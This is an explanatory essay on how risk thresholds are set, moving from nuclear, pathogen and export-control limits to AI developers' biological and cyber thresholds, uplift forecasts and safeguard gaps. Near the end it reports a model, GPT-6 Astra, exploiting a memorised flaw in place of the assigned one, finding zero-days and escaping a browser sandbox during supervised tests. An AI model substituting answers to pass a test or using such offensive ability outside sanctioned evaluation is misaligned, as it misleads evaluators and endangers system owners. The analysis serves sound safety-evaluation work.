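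For a long time the agency also avoided judging how likely any particular government was to cheat. Between 1988 and 1995 it drew up criteria for how often to inspect each type of facility. According to the IAEA, these criteria assumed that any country might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon, whatever else was known about that country. This had a political advantage because inspectors could treat countries alike without accusing any of them.

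But in the 1990s the agency had to respond to the discovery that some countries had nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. A limit on how much material could go missing from a known store was no help with stores that inspectors did not know about. The agency began to look at each country as a whole, and it has designed every new country plan this way since 2014. It now considers six factors, including the country's technical capabilities and cooperation with inspectors, and analyses how the country could obtain material for a weapon. As with missiles, the old number remained in use because people added other judgements to it.

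### Pathogens on and off the list

Nobody can rank microbes by danger on a single scale such as weight or range, so governments list them by name. The United States calls the most closely controlled ones "select agents". Laboratories that hold them must register, secure them and have the government vet their staff. Congress first ordered such a list in 1996, after an Ohio man obtained plague bacteria by mail order.

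The Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 requires the health department, when it lists an agent that threatens people, to consider the effect of exposure on human health, how contagious the agent is and how it spreads, and whether effective drugs and vaccines exist. The department may add other criteria, such as the needs of children. These criteria are closer to a risk assessment than a criterion like a missile's range, because they cover both the severity of an outbreak and society's defences against it. However, the law gives no weights or cut-offs. Experts combine the criteria by judgement, and each agent is either listed or not. The law also requires a review of the list at least every two years.

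A list of names works badly when someone can make a dangerous organism that is not on it. In 2016 David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta assembled horsepox virus from DNA fragments ordered from a company. Horsepox was not a select agent, and it is not known to be dangerous to people. But it is related to smallpox, one of the most tightly controlled viruses in the world. The experiment suggested that others could build smallpox in a similar way, which controls on existing samples would not prevent.

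Regulators have tried to cover some dangers that do not yet have names. In 2021 the United States listed hybrids of the original SARS virus and the virus that causes Covid-19, although it did not list the Covid-19 virus itself. Since an organism's name is a poor proxy for its danger, a more ambitious idea is to control any genetic sequence that would make an organism dangerous. The US National Research Council studied this in *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) and concluded that scientists could not yet predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would have the properties of a select agent.

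### Chasing the computer market

During the Cold War, Western governments restricted exports of powerful computers because the machines were useful for designing nuclear weapons, breaking codes and tracking submarines. By the 1990s the United States measured their speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. This was a calculated maximum for the hardware, and real programs usually ran more slowly.

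Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart asked in *Building on the Basics* (1995) whether any such limit still made sense. They argued that controls made sense only if some applications important to national security required very fast computers, countries of concern had the will and the means to pursue those applications, and the computers had features that made them possible to control. If all three conditions hold, a government can look for a limit between the speed of the fastest machines already too common to control (the lower bound) and the speed at which important military uses begin (the upper bound). If the lower bound rises above the upper one, no useful limit exists.

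The study found that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable and predicted that machines of 7,000 MTOPS would become so by 1997. It also found important American military uses for machines of around 7,000 MTOPS and of 10,000 or more. The government adopted 7,000 as its new limit for civilian buyers in a group of about 50 countries that included China, India and Russia. The limit reflected the market at least as much as any danger that began at 7,000 MTOPS.

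It did not last. The table gives the speeds above which an exporter needed a licence to sell to these countries.

| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

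The civilian limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years. It rose because ordinary business computers had become faster and manufacturers did not want to apply for a licence for each one, not because nuclear weapons had become harder to design. Buyers could also connect many permitted machines into a cluster that exceeded the limit, and a measure of single machines did not account for this. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different formula.

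In 1998, the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, criticised the study behind the 1995 decision. It found that the study lacked empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and had not assessed what countries of concern could do with them. This was a serious gap because the second of the study's three conditions concerned those countries. Without an estimate of how much a faster computer would help a foreign weapons programme, the government could not determine how each increase in the threshold would affect security, although it could determine the effect on exporters.

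### Chips built for the rule

In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule applied only to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power. The score was the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, a standard chip for training AI models, scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

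Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800. It had the same processing power as the A100 but exchanged data more slowly, at 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no licence. Chinese developers lost some efficiency only when they connected large numbers of chips.

The Commerce Department replaced the rule in October 2023. It dropped the data-exchange test, which brought the A800 under control. It also added a measure of performance density, or processing power per unit of chip area, to stop buyers from getting around the rule by combining many smaller chips. For chips with moderate performance density, the new controls started at a processing score of 2,400. Nvidia then produced the H20, which scored 2,368.

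The H20 was much weaker at calculation than Nvidia's best chips, so in one sense the rule had worked. But the H20 could read from its memory faster than the H100, a leading chip that the rule kept out of China. Memory speed matters a lot for running a trained model, and running models became a larger part of AI work with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 after all, and for any other chip that matched its memory or data-exchange speeds. The government let sales resume a few months later.

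A limit can still reduce risk when manufacturers build products just below it. How much it does so depends on how much danger they remove by lowering only the measured quantity. Range is one of the things an attacker needs from a missile, and one that flies 280 km cannot hit a city 400 km away. But Nvidia's engineers could reduce the A100's data-exchange speed and keep most of what made the chip useful.

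### Counting training operations

The number of operations used to train an AI model is a poorer proxy for risk than the model's capabilities, but Koessler and colleagues note that developers can measure this number easily and forecast it early in development. Developers can test capabilities only once they have a model.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer whose model passes the 10^25-operation threshold for presumed systemic risk must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025. The law treats the threshold as a starting point. A developer can argue that its model is safe enough not to count as a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold or change the threshold without new legislation. According to the preamble, the Commission should change it as better algorithms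 and hardware let developers get more out of each operation.

Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. After four years, a developer could match a model that once took 10^25 operations with about 6 × 10^23. A regulator that kept the same limit would catch ever larger models but miss newer ones as capable as those that first worried it. If it lowered the limit each year, it would soon supervise many more developers. Officials running the computer controls of the 1990s had the opposite problem, and raised the limit to keep the number of licences manageable.

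The United States set a higher threshold in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if they trained mainly on biological sequence data. Setting the biological threshold 1,000 times lower shows that officials thought an operation spent on biological data was far more worrying than one spent on ordinary text, although the order gave no estimate of the difference in risk. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A separate rule would have controlled exports of the weights of some models above 10^26 operations, but it never took full effect because his administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule.

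The 10^26 figure is still used in American law at state level, for example in California's SB-53, which took effect in January 2026. By January 2027, and every year after that, a state agency must assess whether the law's definitions need updating.

Experts disagree about how much weight compute should carry. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, questioned 166 specialists in autumn 2024. Some liked that outsiders can verify training compute, while others thought developers could game it or that it would quickly become ineffective. Participants widely agreed that regulators should not use compute alone to decide whether a system's risk is unacceptable. The survey had no direct question about whether thresholds were appropriate, so its results may overstate participants' support for them.

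### Why some limits last

A limit's age is a poor measure of its quality. The missile figure has lasted for decades partly because 35 governments have to agree to change it, and the plutonium figure partly because changing it would be expensive. A better test is whether a limit still does what its designers wanted, and the cases differ on this in three ways.

The most important assumption was that the link between the measure and the harm would stay stable. A first nuclear warhead is heavy because of physics and engineering constraints that change slowly, so payload remained a reasonable guide to nuclear danger even as other uses for missiles multiplied. The amount of plutonium in a bomb also changes slowly. But computing power gets cheaper every year, and people keep finding ways to do more with it, so a limit that was sensible when officials wrote it can be arbitrary by the time they enforce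 it.

A recorded rationale lets people notice when a limit no longer matches the risk it was meant to address. Because Speier wrote down where the 500 kg figure came from, readers can see that it has no bearing on a biological warhead or a precise conventional one. His account is one official's version, and its foreword mentions his dislike of the State Department. The account was also hard to obtain for decades, and the foreword describes some of the regime's texts as "routinely misunderstood to this day". The 7,000 MTOPS limit also had a published rationale, which allowed auditors to identify the missing evidence about foreign weapons programmes.

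Scheduled reviews have limited value. American officials must review the list of select agents every two years, but they cannot add an organism that nobody has thought of. The government revised its computer limits five times between 1999 and 2002, and each revision mainly brought them back into line with the market. A review is useful if the reviewers ask whether the original reasoning still holds, which they can do only if they know what that reasoning was.

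Schuett and colleagues found broad agreement that AI thresholds should be justified, verifiable and future-proof, but no consensus on how to justify any particular one. Even a capability threshold has a less stable link to harm than a warhead's weight does, because attackers and defences can both change. If a developer records its assumptions about attackers and defences, its successors can use them to tell when the threshold needs to change.

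## What risk model lies behind thresholds for biological and chemical weapons?

Outsiders can reconstruct more of a developer's risk model for biological weapons than for most other hazards, because researchers have published forecasts and a laboratory trial. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. One covers "non-novel" weapons, presumably those people already know how to make, and the other covers new kinds. Neither threshold includes a probability, but their wording shows some of the assumptions behind them.

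### Known weapons, phrase by phrase

A model reaches the non-novel threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Focusing on people with this background assumes that they are held back mainly by a lack of skill. If they mostly lacked money, materials or the wish to kill, a model's knowledge would make little difference. It also assumes that there are enough of them to matter, since each can do less damage than a trained virologist but they far outnumber virologists.

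The policy's change log shows how much Anthropic's risk model relied on the number of people with access to unguarded models. In May 2025 the company decided that the safeguards for this kind of threat did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model's weights. It reasoned that the danger came from "large numbers of users having access to unguarded models", which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (one trick that defeats the safeguards for all kinds of requests) than through theft. Anthropic might have decided differently if it had worried mainly about one determined expert.

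The threshold doesn't account for how many people would try to build a weapon. When Anthropic adopted stronger safeguards in 2025, it said it could no longer rule out uplift to people with basic science backgrounds "if they were to try" to develop such weapons.

"Significantly help" gives no number for uplift, which could be relative or absolute. If a model raises someone's chance of success from one in a million to one in 100,000, the chance grows tenfold, but this adds only about one success per 110,000 attempts. Raising the chance from 10% to 20% only doubles it, but adds one success per ten attempts. Expected harm depends on the absolute increase. The standard for safeguards uses the same word, because a developer should argue that users will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". A reader therefore needs a number for "significantly" to decide both whether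 a model has reached the threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough.

"Create/obtain and deploy" covers the whole path from the idea to the attack. An attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If three stages have chances of 50%, 5% and 50%, the overall chance is 1.25%. A model that raises the first chance to 60% increases the overall chance to only 1.5%, while one that raises the second to 10% increases it to 2.5%. Testers therefore need to know which stage is hardest, but this threshold does not identify it.

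"Serious potential for catastrophic damages" combines the size of the harm with the chance that a successful attack would be that bad. Anthropic gives no death toll here. Grouping chemical and biological weapons also hides a large difference in severity, because a contagious disease can spread far from where it is released, whereas a chemical cannot multiply. The forecasts later in this section cover only epidemics, so they do not help estimate the risk from chemical weapons.

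Anthropic does not specify a baseline for this threshold, so readers cannot tell whether to compare a model with the internet alone or with AI models already on sale.

### What changes for novel weapons

A model reaches the novel threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. Anthropic describes this threshold in more detail than the one for known weapons. Its scenario involves a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model lets the team do work that would have required recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists if the team had, for example, only the best AI models of 2023. The weapon must be able to cause an event comparable to Covid-19 or worse.

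This risk model assumes few, capable attackers, and each success is far deadlier than in the earlier example, where ten attempts a year gave 100 expected deaths a year. In an invented example, one expert team tries every ten years, an AI model adds 1 percentage point to its chance of success, and a success kills 10 million people. The AI model then adds 0.1 × 0.01 × 10 million = 10,000 expected deaths a year. A developer that looked only at the number of attackers would wrongly rank this risk below the earlier one.

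The threshold also assumes that the main obstacle for a team is getting a specialist's help. At present a team has to recruit one of a few hundred people, most of whom would presumably refuse, and some might report the request. A model that could replace the specialist would supply the missing knowledge and remove the need to recruit one. But if teams fail mainly for other reasons, such as poor management or trouble with equipment, such a model would add less risk than the threshold implies.

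Anthropic changed the threshold's wording in May 2026. Previously, under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, cause damage "far beyond" that of catastrophes such as Covid-19. The new wording requires the model to provide more help but allows for less severe damage. Anthropic said it wanted the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern".

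The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the company's models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. That uplift would have met the old threshold's test of "significantly help", although Anthropic could still have argued that its models fell short of the threshold because the resulting weapons would not be far worse than Covid-19. Without numbers for uplift and severity, nobody outside the company can tell whether the new threshold allows more risk than the old one.

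Anthropic recommends much stronger safeguards for novel weapons than for known ones. Even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or steal it. Meeting this standard would probably require the second-highest of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will continuously meet its recommendation for known weapons. It makes no such prediction for novel weapons, for which it plans protections at least as strong as its present ones, applied to more uses of its models. It also says it will tell policymakers about the most worrying threats.

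### From intent to expected harm

The earlier formula for expected harm, R = N × Δp × H, needs more detail for weapons. N depends on how many people have the intent and how often they act on it. Δp depends on the chance of success with and without AI, and on how often safeguards stop an attacker from getting the model's help:

> added expected harm per year = people with intent × attempts per person per year × (success with AI − success without AI) × share of attempts that safeguards miss × harm per success

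Suppose that 1,000 people want to carry out a biological or chemical attack and that one in 100 of them tries each year, for a total of ten attempts. AI help raises each attempt's chance of success from 0.1% to 1.1%, but safeguards stop 90% of attackers from getting that help. If a successful attack kills 10,000 people, the added harm is 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 100 deaths a year. A tenfold error in any of these factors changes the result tenfold. The two success rates affect the result only through the difference between them.

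In this model, an attacker stopped by the safeguards still has the same chance of success as without AI, which is not zero. A developer can sometimes lower that chance by reporting the person to the authorities.

| Link | Available evidence | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| People with intent | Cases that developers noticed and reported | Judgement |
| Attempts per year | Historical attacks and plots, almost all before modern AI | Judgement |
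| Success without AI | A randomised trial of part of the process | Some data |
| Success with AI | The same trial, with models from mid-2025 | Some data, already dated |
| Harm per success | Past epidemics and expert opinion | Judgement |
| Share that safeguards stop | Developers' own tests and reviews of incidents | Data on tests, judgement about real attackers |

Developers have a little evidence about who might try to make these weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven types of harmful activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the company blocked scientists who were using its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". These scientists were not the novices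 described in the non-novel threshold. However, "could support" does not establish what they intended, and a developer only learns about the people it catches on its own service. A few such cases show that some users are worrying, but reveal very little about how many there are.

### What experts forecast

Another approach is to ask experts for the final probability and let them weigh the links themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%. Both groups then estimated the chance under various assumptions about AI, and the generalists' answers were similar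 to the experts'.

Multiplying each probability by a death toll gives the implied expected harm. The study's definition sets a minimum of 100,000 deaths, so the third column is a lower bound. The last column shows the expected harm from the same forecasts if the average epidemic kills a million people.

| Assumption about 2028 | Median expert's probability | Expected deaths a year (100,000 per epidemic) | Expected deaths a year (1 million per epidemic) |
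|---|---|---|---|
| No particular assumption | 0.3% | 300 | 3,000 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% | 1,250 | 12,500 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 400 | 4,000 |

If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the added risk would be 0.95 percentage points. Safeguards would remove 0.85 points of that, or about 89%. But these safeguards include a legal requirement for synthetic DNA companies to screen their customers and orders, as well as measures against jailbreaks. An AI developer can provide only the measures against jailbreaks, so a company that used the 0.4% figure to defend its own release would be relying on legislators and DNA companies for the screening.

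These are medians, which are a poor basis for estimating expected harm when forecasts differ widely. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a later survey of 77 forecasters, in which the median for a similar event was again 0.3%. A quarter of the forecasters put it at 0.005% or less, and another quarter at 1% or more. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the first group expects no more than five deaths a year and the second expects at least 1,000. The later survey also counted accidental releases, such as laboratory leaks, and outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage, so some of the baseline risk does not come from attackers.

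*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers only epidemics caused by lone attackers. It estimates their probability from the links in the chain of events leading to one, using historical cases, expert opinion and the frequency of comparable events. If AI enabled an extra 10% of people with science degrees to synthesise pathogens as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly probability of such an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report equates this increase with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. Dividing 12,000 by the increase of 0.85 percentage points gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

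In a second version of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities*, the probability rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, with about 10,000 expected deaths and $120 billion in damage. These figures imply 2 million deaths per epidemic and about $12 million of damage per death. The first version has about $8 million of damage per death, which is why the second can have fewer deaths but more damage. The reviewers, who were subject experts and forecasters, arrived at similar medians, and all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

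The first version's increase of 0.85 points is close to the Forecasting Research Institute's 0.95, but the assumptions behind them differ. Suppose risk rises in proportion to the share of people with the necessary laboratory skill. If an extra 10% of people adds 0.85 points, giving everyone the skill would add 8.5 points, or about one epidemic every 12 years. In the institute's study, giving half of non-experts the skill adds 0.95 points (assuming hardly any have it now), so giving it to everyone would add 1.9 points, or one epidemic every 53 years. The two estimates of how often people would cause an epidemic if skill were no obstacle therefore differ by a factor of more than four. The gap may arise partly because one report includes help with planning and the studies consider different groups of people. The rest reflects judgements about intent, attempts and the other stages of an attack,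 for which there is the least data.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) directly tested the link between AI and practical skill. The trial recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models had no safety classifiers, so the trial measured uplift without that safeguard. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

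Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed a core sequence of three tasks, which was the main outcome. The difference was not statistically significant. With so few successes, the data were compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

The researchers planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI, far higher than the rates they saw. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

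After the trial, the team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The same model gave an uplift of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so it would be wrong to cube the single-task figure to get the uplift for three tasks in a row.

There were other signs of a modest benefit. The team divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. People who got further might have finished given more time, which a real attacker might have. But heavier users of AI did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

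These results test the uplift assumption for only one group of people, one part of the process and one generation of models. They are evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models turned novices into competent virologists, since the models probably made a typical task no more than 2.6 times as easy to complete. The results do not show that uplift was zero.

The trial also left out several stages of a real attack. Participants had an equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire materials. They worked on separate tasks, some simplified, and never had to combine them into a complete project. These omissions could bias the result in either direction. AI might be more useful for planning and finding supplies than for hands-on laboratory work, in which case the trial underestimates its help. Or nearly everyone might fail at the missing stages with or without AI, and then even a large uplift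 in the laboratory would cause few extra attacks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Participants received only four hours of training in using AI, and more specialised biology tools have appeared since.

Anthropic supported the trial but found that it did not settle the question. It describes biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing is not strong evidence that the risk is high. Laboratory studies provide better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

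### From laboratory skill to deaths

Parry and colleagues also asked their 77 forecasters to predict the trial's results. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core sequence. The virologists' medians, 30% and 40%, were furthest off. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Most evidently thought novices' laboratory skill was only part of the risk.

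The forecasters also considered hypothetical repeats of the trial. If 5% of the AI group finished the core sequence, the median risk of an outbreak was 0.3%. At 25% it was 0.7%, and at 50% it was 1.3%. These answers lie close to a straight line:

> yearly risk of an outbreak ≈ 0.2% + 0.02 × share of novices who succeed

On this reading, about 0.2 percentage points of the risk would remain even if no novice could do the work, presumably because of accidents, experts and governments. Each additional percentage point in novices' success rate adds 0.02 percentage points of risk. If an outbreak kills 100,000 people, that is 20 more expected deaths a year.

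This gives a rough way to put a number on "significantly help". A developer that tolerated 100 additional expected deaths a year could accept a rise of five percentage points in novices' success rate. If an outbreak killed a million people, the developer could accept a rise of only half a percentage point.

Even if a developer accepted the forecasters' view of every other link, it could not tell with confidence from the trial whether the mid-2025 models crossed the five-point line and so exceeded a tolerance of 100 deaths. An uplift of 1.32 would raise the success rate from 6.6% to 8.7% and add about 40 expected deaths a year. At the top of the interval, an uplift of 2.35 would raise the rate to 15.5% and add about 180. At the bottom, AI would make novices slightly less successful and reduce expected deaths. A much larger trial could narrow the interval, but the line would still depend on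 the opinions of 77 people.

Comparing the two surveys also shows a problem with using test scores as a proxy. In the 2025 study, experts' estimates rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI matched top virologists on a troubleshooting test, which most of them did not expect before 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025. The institute surveyed the later group after o3's result, and that group put the risk at 0.3%, rather than the roughly 1.5% that the earlier estimate implied. The comparison is imperfect because the groups were different people answering slightly different questions. Still, it suggests that the first group thought a model with that score would be much more useful in practice than the second group did. A threshold based on the score would have relied on the first group's assumption.

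### How much safeguards stop

The share of attackers that safeguards stop is partly the developer's choice, because stricter filters also block legitimate scientists. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut the number of biology requests its model Fable 5 blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The risk might hardly change if nearly all of the blocked requests came from students and researchers, so the 85% figure does not show how many more attackers get through. To measure that, Anthropic would need to know how many of the blocked requests came from people with bad intentions, which is again the link with the least data.

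Safeguards that work well in tests can also be missing where they are needed. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's risk model.

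Anthropic later used one of its models to search the transcripts. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, but all except 62 came from the company's own teams or from people testing for dangerous behaviour. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This accident provides only weak evidence about intent, although tens of thousands of people had access to unfiltered models and apparently none used them to pursue a weapon. When an event has not occurred among 50,000 people, the usual 95% upper limit on its rate is 3 in 50,000. Among ten million users, that would allow up to 600 people with bad intentions. The contractors are also unlikely to be typical of users, and they may not have known that the filters were off.

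Anthropic had rated the risk from its models as "very low" in February 2026, without considering the feedback platforms. Because of the discovery, it revised that rating to "low" in August, although the models' capabilities in February had not changed. It also concluded that similar gaps were now more likely to exist without its knowledge, so an estimate of how many attackers its safeguards miss has to allow for routes that nobody has tested.

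## What do thresholds for cyberattacks and automated AI research assume?

Very few people have ever tried to start an epidemic, but criminals attack computer systems every day. Analysts can count these attacks and measure their costs, so a developer that underestimates the risk may find out within months. Automated AI research has no past cases to study, because nobody has yet seen what happens when AI does nearly all the research on its own successors.

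### The High threshold for cyberattacks

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI's two examples are automating whole attacks against "reasonably hardened targets" and automating the discovery and use of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", presumably flaws that would be useful in a real attack.

"Bottlenecks to scaling" concerns the number of attacks. OpenAI worries that models will multiply familiar kinds of attack and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. This worry assumes that a shortage of skilled labour now limits attacks. But a ransomware gang, which locks up victims' data and demands payment, may already be able to break into more companies than it has time to extort. In that case, a model that automated the break-ins would add few successful crimes.

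"Automating" an attack means doing the attacker's work, not just speeding it up. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that models might massively boost human attackers before the models can automate anything. If an attack takes 100 hours of skilled work and a model does 90 of them, the same people can launch ten times as many attacks while still doing part of each one. OpenAI could count such a model as High, because the word "including" before its two examples allows for others, but it doesn't have to.

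OpenAI's first example covers attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, so a model that could break into only badly protected small businesses would not fit it, however many such businesses there are. The threshold also doesn't specify how much damage each attack must do. At $1 million per successful attack, 200,000 successful attacks would cause $200 billion of damage, roughly where OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins. OpenAI's requirement that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy also fits a single disaster better than 200,000 crimes spread over a year.

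OpenAI's legal compliance document uses a much lower figure of $1 billion or 50 deaths, but applies it to "a single incident", so a thousand separate thefts of $5 million each would cost $5 billion without reaching it. OpenAI also states in the document that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyber offence, but doesn't include the estimates there.

OpenAI compares biological uplift with the tools available in 2021, but its High cyber threshold refers only to "existing" bottlenecks, a baseline that changes as attackers and defenders adopt AI. OpenAI plans to help improve defensive tools once a model reaches the High threshold, so it expects defenders to benefit from AI too, but it doesn't estimate how soon.

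### The Critical threshold

A model can reach the Critical threshold in two ways. One is to find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't know about) "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The other is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

The number of attackers matters much less for cyberattack thresholds. OpenAI warns of catastrophe from "unilateral actors" who hack military or industrial systems, so a single attacker might be enough. It considers attacks that use new zero-days especially serious because they are "unpredictable and scarce". A model that could find many zero-days would end that scarcity.

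It would do so for defenders as well, and a software maker has to fix each flaw only once. The damage therefore depends on who finds a flaw first and how quickly users install the fix. Suppose defenders find a flaw, and every 30 days users install the fix on half of the machines that are still vulnerable. If attackers discover the same flaw 30 days after the fix comes out, half of the machines are still exposed. After 90 days, only an eighth are. A head start helps defenders much less if the flaw is in industrial equipment that owners rarely update, or if the two sides find different flaws.

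*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes when a company runs the model on its own servers, because small-scale misuse will probably be discovered before large-scale misuse occurs, and the company can then withdraw the model. This argument is good for ransomware but weaker for the Critical threshold, where the first serious misuse could itself be a disaster. It fails if someone steals the model's weights.

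Anthropic has no cyber threshold. According to GovAI, the company's February 2026 rewrite removed its references to cyber operations without explanation, possibly because the company thinks such operations are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for harms on the scale of existential threats, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm is much broader. The two companies could therefore differ on whether to have a cyber threshold even if they expect cyberattacks to do the same amount of damage.

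### Putting numbers on AI-assisted attacks

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has tried to make these judgements explicit. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides cyber risk into scenarios, each for a typical kind of attack. Each scenario has four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that every step of an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack causes.

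The results come as an overall change in risk and three types of uplift. Volume uplift is an increase in the number of attacks, efficacy uplift is an increase in their chance of success, and target uplift is the ability to go after larger, richer or better defended victims. Some invented numbers show how the three combine:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Type of uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 100 | None |
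| Attacks per group per year | 50 | 100 | Volume |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | Efficacy |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $1 million | Target |
| Expected damage per year | $50 million | $300 million | All three |

Expected damage rises sixfold, although no single factor more than doubles. It would triple even without the extra attacks, so a developer that watched only for automation and volume could miss that increase. Defenders can use AI to lower the chance that an attack succeeds, but returning that chance to its pre-AI level would still leave the expected damage at $200 million. To bring the damage back to $50 million, they would have to cut the chance to 0.5%, a quarter of its pre-AI level.

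SaferAI relies on experts to connect these factors to test results. Its companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes asking them to imagine that a particular benchmark task is the hardest one a model can do, meaning that the model succeeds at it more than nine times out of ten and also manages the easier tasks. The experts then estimate, for example, how likely a crime group with full access to that model would be to develop a certain type of malware. The researchers use a four-step procedure to reduce overconfidence in the answers.

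A developer could use such a model to see which assumption matters most and to replace it when better data are available. Analysts can check the "without AI" column against real incidents. The "with AI" column still depends on opinion, and each estimate is only as reliable as the benchmark it uses. Once an AI model can do the hardest task, it cannot score higher, and the experts' answers give no guidance about more capable models.

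### What "cannot rule out" meant for Astra

OpenAI had this problem with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, even when it used the least reasoning. OpenAI suspected this score was too high because Astra had seen old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different published one from memory instead.

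OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws in a browser component, all of which became public after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reports that Astra found and used two zero-days during this test. Company experts also gave Astra two real targets, a browser and the core of an operating system, and supervised it without suggesting ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It took less than 12 hours to gain full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account.

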